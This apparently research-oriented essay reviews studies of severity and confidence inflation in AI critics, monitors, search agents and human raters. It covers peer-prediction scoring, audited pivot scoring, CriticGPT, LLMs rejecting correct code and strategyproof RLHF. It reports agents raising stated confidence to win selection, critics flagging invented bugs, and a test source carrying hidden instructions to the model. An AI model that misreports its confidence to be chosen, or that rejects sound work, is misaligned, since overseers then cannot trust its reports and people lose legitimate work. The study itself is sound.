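Language models can apply these methods to ordinary text, where two reports rarely match word for word. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, used one to decide which web sources to trust. For each question they created four reliable documents, one that was correct but thin, and two unreliable ones, one with hidden instructions to the model. The model listed claims from other documents, recorded whether each source supported or contradicted them, and scored the sources with a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's method. It then summarized only the sources that scored high enough.

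| Method | Correct answers, 1,100 search questions | Correct answers, 1,299 questions in six subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Keeping only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Peer-prediction scores | 72.3% | 77.1% |

Jiang and colleagues also added four sources that contradicted every claim, much like a panel that always writes "severe". Majority scoring rewarded them, while peer prediction scored them near zero. A harder test would be four sources that repeat the same false story and otherwise tell the truth, because the method's guarantee assumes that sources make their mistakes independently.

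Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested peer prediction on reviews of 100 papers submitted to ICLR in 2023. They compared 30 review strategies. One used the real human reviews. In the others, GPT-4o-mini was instructed how to take notes on a paper, for example by misrepresenting its method or making minimal effort, and then wrote a review from the notes. The same model then judged whether pairs of reviews were about the same paper. The score is the share of same-paper pairs it recognised, plus the share of different-paper pairs it told apart, minus 1. As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, generic reviews should earn little because they fit any paper equally well.

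On average, good-faith strategies scored 1.82 standard deviations above problematic ones. When the model instead judged which review was better without seeing the paper, it preferred the problematic ones by 1.69 standard deviations. When it could see the paper, it preferred the good-faith ones, but by only 0.26 standard deviations.

A single comparison provides little evidence, though this isn't apparent from the averages. When the method compared a pair of faithful reviews with a pair in which only one was faithful, it scored the fully faithful pair higher just 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores for particular strategies show why the margin is so small.

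| Type of review | Peer-prediction score | Judge's score without the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Minimal effort | 0.894 | 0.777 |
| Altered results | 0.893 | 0.750 |
| Real human reviews | 0.818 | 0.383 |
| Misrepresented method | 0.758 | 0.913 |

A review with altered results scored almost as well as a faithful one, and better than the real human reviews. It mentioned the same paper-specific details, and the method rewards shared details whether or not they are right. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test reviewers who pad their reports with such details to raise their scores. The corresponding figure for translations and summaries was better, between 70% and 77%. Newer models might do better on reviews too, since GPT-4o-mini was small even for its time.

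Even with a better model, this wouldn't be a test for severity inflation. Robertson and Koyejo classified "harsh critique", which focuses disproportionately on a paper's weaknesses, as a good-faith strategy because such a review still conveys information about the paper. A reviewer who describes every flaw accurately but calls each one fatal could therefore earn a high score.

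## Do AI critics and monitors inflate severity?

The model in Robertson and Koyejo's test wrote harsh reviews because it was instructed to. Many language models now work as *critics*, which point out faults in a piece of work, or as *monitors*, which flag anything in another system's output that looks dangerous. If one of them calls a harmless defect critical without such an instruction, the likely causes are a prompt that described a payoff favouring high scores, training that rewarded finding faults, or an error of judgement. Only a response to a payoff is clearly severity inflation, because the model then reports a higher severity than it first estimated. The causes need different remedies, since a better payoff won't correct a mistaken estimate.

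### A payoff in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of a payoff by asking models to restate their confidence. Six agents competed on each of 200 web search questions. Two ran on the model Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent offered material for an answer and stated the probability that the material was relevant. A coordinator used the material from the two agents that stated the highest probabilities (top-K selection with K = 2).

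The researchers treated the first probability as the agent's belief, then asked for a probability again under three descriptions of the payoff. In the first, nothing depended on the answer. In the second, the agent gained by being selected. In the third, it also earned a Brier score for accuracy.

| Payoff described | Change in confidence compared with no payoff | Average distance from first answer | Agents crossing the cutoff |
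|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The last column covers only agents whose first answer was too low for selection. Merely asking again moved answers by 0.185 on average but moved no agent across the cutoff, so random variation can't explain the 95.8%. The Brier score removed about two-thirds of the added confidence. Half of the agents still crossed, because a small exaggeration near a cutoff reduces accuracy only slightly.

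The models may have been playing the role the prompt gave them, and the experiment can't show that they had goals of their own. This may not matter to a team that uses such models, because a prompt that mentions that only the two most severe findings will reach an engineer describes much the same incentive.

Better calibration doesn't solve the problem either. After the agents discussed their estimates, the average Brier penalty of their beliefs fell from 0.414 to 0.198. Zhou and colleagues then used a program to choose the report that gave each agent the highest reward under selection and a Brier score. On only 2.5% of questions, the coordinator's choice matched the one that the improved beliefs supported.

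### Charging for the place an item takes

Boutilier's remedy is to deduct from an agent's pay whatever it gains from the decision. Zhou and colleagues add a charge for displacing somebody else's item. Their *Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism* has four parts:

1. It deducts the agent's benefit from being selected.
2. It audits a random share of all items. If a selected item proves relevant, the agent earns the value of its place.
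3. It charges a selected agent for the value that the other agents' items lose because of its selection, judged by their reports.
4. It pays a Brier score on audited items.

As in the audits described earlier, payments that depend on an audit go up in proportion as audits become rarer.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1 point. Ana thinks her finding has a 0.5 chance of being real, and a rival reports 0.6. If she writes 0.7, she takes the place. She expects to earn 0.5 for the finding but loses 0.6 through the deduction for displacing the rival, a net loss of 0.1. She also loses 0.04 in accuracy for exaggerating, which brings her total loss to 0.14. Under Boutilier's payment, she would lose only the 0.04.

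The charge matters most near the cutoff. If the rival reports 0.51 and Ana writes 0.52, she loses 0.0004 from the accuracy penalty and 0.01 from the charge. The accuracy penalty shrinks with the square of the gap, but the loss from the charge shrinks only in proportion to it. To get similar protection from the Brier score alone, Zhou and colleagues had to multiply its weight by about eight, which multiplies the variance that audits add to those payments by 64.

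The researchers did not test the new mechanism on models working unaided. In one test, the models could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report without marking the best one. With selection and a Brier score, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, more than without the calculator. The calculator may have shown them that exaggerating would raise their expected payoff, although they could also see their competitors' reports this time. Boutilier's payment reduced the figure to 2.1%, and the new mechanism reduced it to 0.8%. But Boutilier's payment led to exactly the right selection on 92.5% of questions, compared with 85.5% for the new mechanism.

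The new mechanism does better when agents miscalculate. In a replay where a program chose the reports, small random errors in the payoffs changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under Boutilier's payment and 11.2% under the new mechanism. Both perform poorly if the organisation misjudges the benefit of being selected. When its estimate was exactly right, the right selection was made in 100% of cases under both, but with an error of 5%, this fell to about 15% under Boutilier's payment and 46.5% under the new mechanism.

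Rare audits also make the payments erratic. When each item had a 10% chance of an audit, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing. In more than half of the cases, none of the six agents was audited. The guarantee also assumes that agents don't collude, have no outside stake and care only about their average payoff in the current round. Because each item is fixed before the agent reports, the mechanism doesn't deter an agent from inventing a more alarming finding.

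### How confidence differs from severity

The agents in the search experiment were vouching for their own material. An AI bug hunter is in a similar position when only the top findings get attention, since calling its finding severe also promotes it. The analogy is weaker for a critic that grades somebody else's work and has nothing to promote. We can also learn little from it about fear of blame. And relevance in the experiment was a yes-or-no matter with a recorded answer, whereas severity comes in degrees that people dispute.

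Zhou and colleagues' other setting is closer to severity reporting. For each of 50 database failures, six specialist agents investigated different possible causes, and the two that reported the most confidence had their diagnoses escalated. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, the escalated diagnoses met the benchmark's standard for success 50% of the time. Adding a Brier score raised this to 62.7%, and the new mechanism raised it to 90.7%. But a program again chose the reports that would earn the most reward, so these figures show how much harm skilled exaggeration could do, not how often models would exaggerate.

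### Training a critic to find faults

A critic can learn to overflag even if no prompt mentions rewards. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned high rewards in training. If a critic gains a point for each real flaw it flags and loses a point for each false alarm, it scores highest on average by flagging anything more than 50% likely to be a real flaw. If false alarms carry no penalty, it scores highest by flagging everything.

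A penalty also works only if the grader recognises false alarms. If the grader mistakes half of them for real flaws, a false alarm earns a point as often as it loses one. False alarms then don't lower the critic's average score, so flagging everything is again the best policy. A critic can follow this policy without believing that the flaws are real or intending to mislead anyone.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early large-scale attempt to train such a critic, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of it. CriticGPT's reward came from a model that predicted their ratings of overall quality. The contractors had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks, so flagging more flaws did not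 automatically earn a higher reward.

The trade-off remained even so. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs, but they were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. OpenAI controlled the balance with a search that drew 28 samples for each piece of code and chose the critique with the highest value of

predicted quality + bonus × number of passages flagged

Suppose one critique has a predicted quality of 2 and flags two passages, while another has a predicted quality of 1.5 and flags five. If each flag adds a bonus of 0.1, the first critique scores higher, 2.2 to 2. If each flag adds 0.3, the second scores higher, 3 to 2.6. A team that sets the bonus too high will get false alarms.

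Some false alarms may be worth tolerating. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. Contractors who started from its critiques, and could delete comments they thought were wrong, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. The contractors were biased too, typically rating their own critiques more highly than independent raters did.

Most of the training code contained an inserted bug, which could itself lead a critic to overestimate the chance of a fault in other code. Suppose 90% of the training code is faulty, and the evidence about one piece of it is three times as likely if the code is correct. The chance of a fault is still 75%. If only 10% of the code in actual use is faulty, the same evidence implies a chance of less than 4%. A critic that still uses the fault rate from training will therefore flag too much code because it is miscalibrated.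 McAleese and colleagues had a good reason to insert bugs, though, because raters agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, and training on it produced worse critics.

CriticGPT shows that a critic can catch more bugs while also inventing more, but not how much a reward for the number of flaws would have increased the invented bugs. Researchers could measure this by training two critics that differ only in the penalty for false alarms and running both on correct code.

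More recent work has measured how AI reviewers behave but has not isolated the effect of their training. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI review systems 174 changes to open-source Python programs, each with a known defect. The best systems found only about a third of the defects. When allowed to criticise and revise their own reviews, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 each found about 33%, but GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower.

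Every change in this test contained a defect, so the test doesn't measure how often the systems object to correct code. It does show that AI judges can differ in strictness on the same material. Three models judged every comment, and each of the nine systems got its highest usefulness rate from GPT-5.4 and its lowest from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Pereira and colleagues advise comparing systems only when the same judge scored them.

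### Rejecting correct code

Researchers can measure false alarms only on work they know is sound. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of more than 700 programming tasks. They asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement. With one prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. With another, they also had to give an explanation, and with the fullest, they had to explain and fix any fault they claimed to find. The table gives the results for one of the three sets of tasks.

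| Model | Correct code rejected, yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
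| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix faults than when they only gave a verdict. The models are old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. They also gave verdicts, not severity scores, and some rejections may have come from a reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement.

Whether the stricter prompt is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a bug than to reject a correct program. On another set of tasks, asking GPT-4o to explain and fix faults cut the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but made it reject 267 more correct ones. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, the change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. If only a tenth of programs are buggy, a miss has to be at least 126 times as bad.

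Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the wrong rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48%, the model claimed a logic error, often without an example that would expose it. In 14% it cited a requirement that wasn't in the task, in 13% it claimed a nonexistent error at a boundary, such as the last item in a list, and in 12% it misread the task. The reason was rarely style or speed. When GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, the model had usually rejected the code while giving reasons to accept it.

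This complicates the test for strategy, because the verdicts changed even though the program and the payoffs stayed the same. The models may have taken the request for a fix as a hint that something needed fixing. The test therefore works only if nothing in the prompt changes except the payoff.

To reduce wrong rejections, Jin and Chen run the model's proposed fix as well as the original program. They accept the original if both pass the tests and behave alike, because the fix was unnecessary, or if only the original passes. They reject it if only the fix passes. If both fail, the model gets up to two more attempts. On the tasks in the table, wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on average across the five models, and the models accepted only slightly more buggy code.

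The remedy had an unusual advantage because it used the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key. A real team may have few tests, and those tests can miss bugs.

### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

In another case, Agarwal used more than 80 AI agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten agents assigned to review one supposed flaw all confirmed it, and Agarwal describes the whole group as having endorsed it. They gave it a CVSS score of 5.9, but running the code showed that the flaw did not exist.

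The supposed attack was to send OpenSSL altered messages and learn a secret from differences in its responses. The agents assumed that an altered message with valid formatting would produce the real encryption key, but only the original message does. An altered message produces a wrong key, and OpenSSL then fails just as it does when the formatting is invalid. A separate agent compiled the library and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys gave identical results, so an attacker would have learned nothing from the responses.

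This can happen without anyone exaggerating, and it happened here even though some of the agents had been told to attack the claim. The agents shared a false assumption, so adding agents increased agreement without adding independent evidence. Agarwal cites a 2025 finding by Kim and colleagues that when two language models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time.

A majority vote removes errors only if reviewers make them independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 30% of correct programs. Their errors could all be independent. Alternatively, all the reviewers could wrongly reject the same 20% of correct programs, and each could independently reject 12.5% of the rest, which also gives 30% overall.

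| Number of reviewers | Correct programs rejected by a majority, independent errors | Correct programs rejected by a majority, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 21% |
| 25 | 2% | 20% |

Adding reviewers can't bring the last column below 20%. A median has the same weakness. If a defect deserves a 3 and every reviewer sincerely believes it is an 8, the median is 8. Moulin's theorem guarantees that reviewers can't gain by misreporting, but their beliefs can still be wrong.

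Shared errors can also lead reviewers to understate severity. Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they thought an attack would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. An agent with a different task found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough, and the flaw later received a CVE entry.

A model from a different family can catch some of these errors. In Agarwal's work on another program, such a model found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that the original family had approved. But different families can still share assumptions, and one person ran all of these campaigns, refining the method along the way. The OpenSSL case supports running a test more strongly than it supports any particular mix of models.

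### Human raters who steer the training

An AI monitor can also learn to exaggerate from people. If raters knowingly overstate how harmful borderline answers are, a model trained on their labels may exaggerate too, even if it has no incentive to. The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare or score a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kinds of answers they prefer.

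If the scores in Conitzer and colleagues' example were combined by taking the median, the evaluator would gain nothing by entering a 0 instead of a 3, because the result would be 6 either way. But this protection applies to separate scores on a single scale. When people compare answers instead, standard training methods can work like a *Borda count*, which awards points for each place in a ranking. Kube and Puppe's voters used this kind of rule, and some gained by ranking a strong rival last.

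*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who compare answers to steer the trained model. Each rater gives a certain weight to each feature of an answer, such as caution or detail, and the aim is to maximise the raters' average satisfaction. The paper proves that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, one rater disagrees with all the others and gains influence by claiming to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to any of them.

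Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, a method that fully protects against strategic scoring (a "strategy-proof" method) can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. The reason goes back to Gibbard and Satterthwaite, who showed that, without further assumptions, a strategy-proof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options.

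Suppose answer A is worth 1 to the first of five raters and nothing to the others, while answer B is worth 0.9 to the first rater and 1 to each of the others. A method that always picks the first rater's favorite chooses A, with an average value of 0.2, although B would have given 0.98. With a method that can choose only between two fixed answers, both may be worthless to everyone. These are worst cases, and the loss will be smaller when raters mostly agree.

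Kleine Buening and colleagues reduce the loss by accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives each feature, then takes the median for each feature. It chooses the behaviour with the best worst case, given the uncertainty in the estimates. The method assumes that the model can vary each feature independently. Without that assumption, taking separate medians is risky, as Dietrich and List showed for linked quantities.

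With *d* features and *n* comparisons from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The loss in average satisfaction is at most roughly proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

Both formulas leave out factors that depend on how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. Adding raters shrinks the first term of the loss but increases the second. A company that doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each rater to keep the second term from growing.

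This work proves what strategic raters could do but doesn't measure how often real raters do it. Like Moulin's theorem, it is about what raters want, which may differ from what they believe.

Designers can also train the aggregation rule itself, penalising it for the most any participant could gain by lying. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for auctions. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that the search for that gain can miss the most profitable lie, so a rule that seems to remove the incentive to lie in training may still reward lying.
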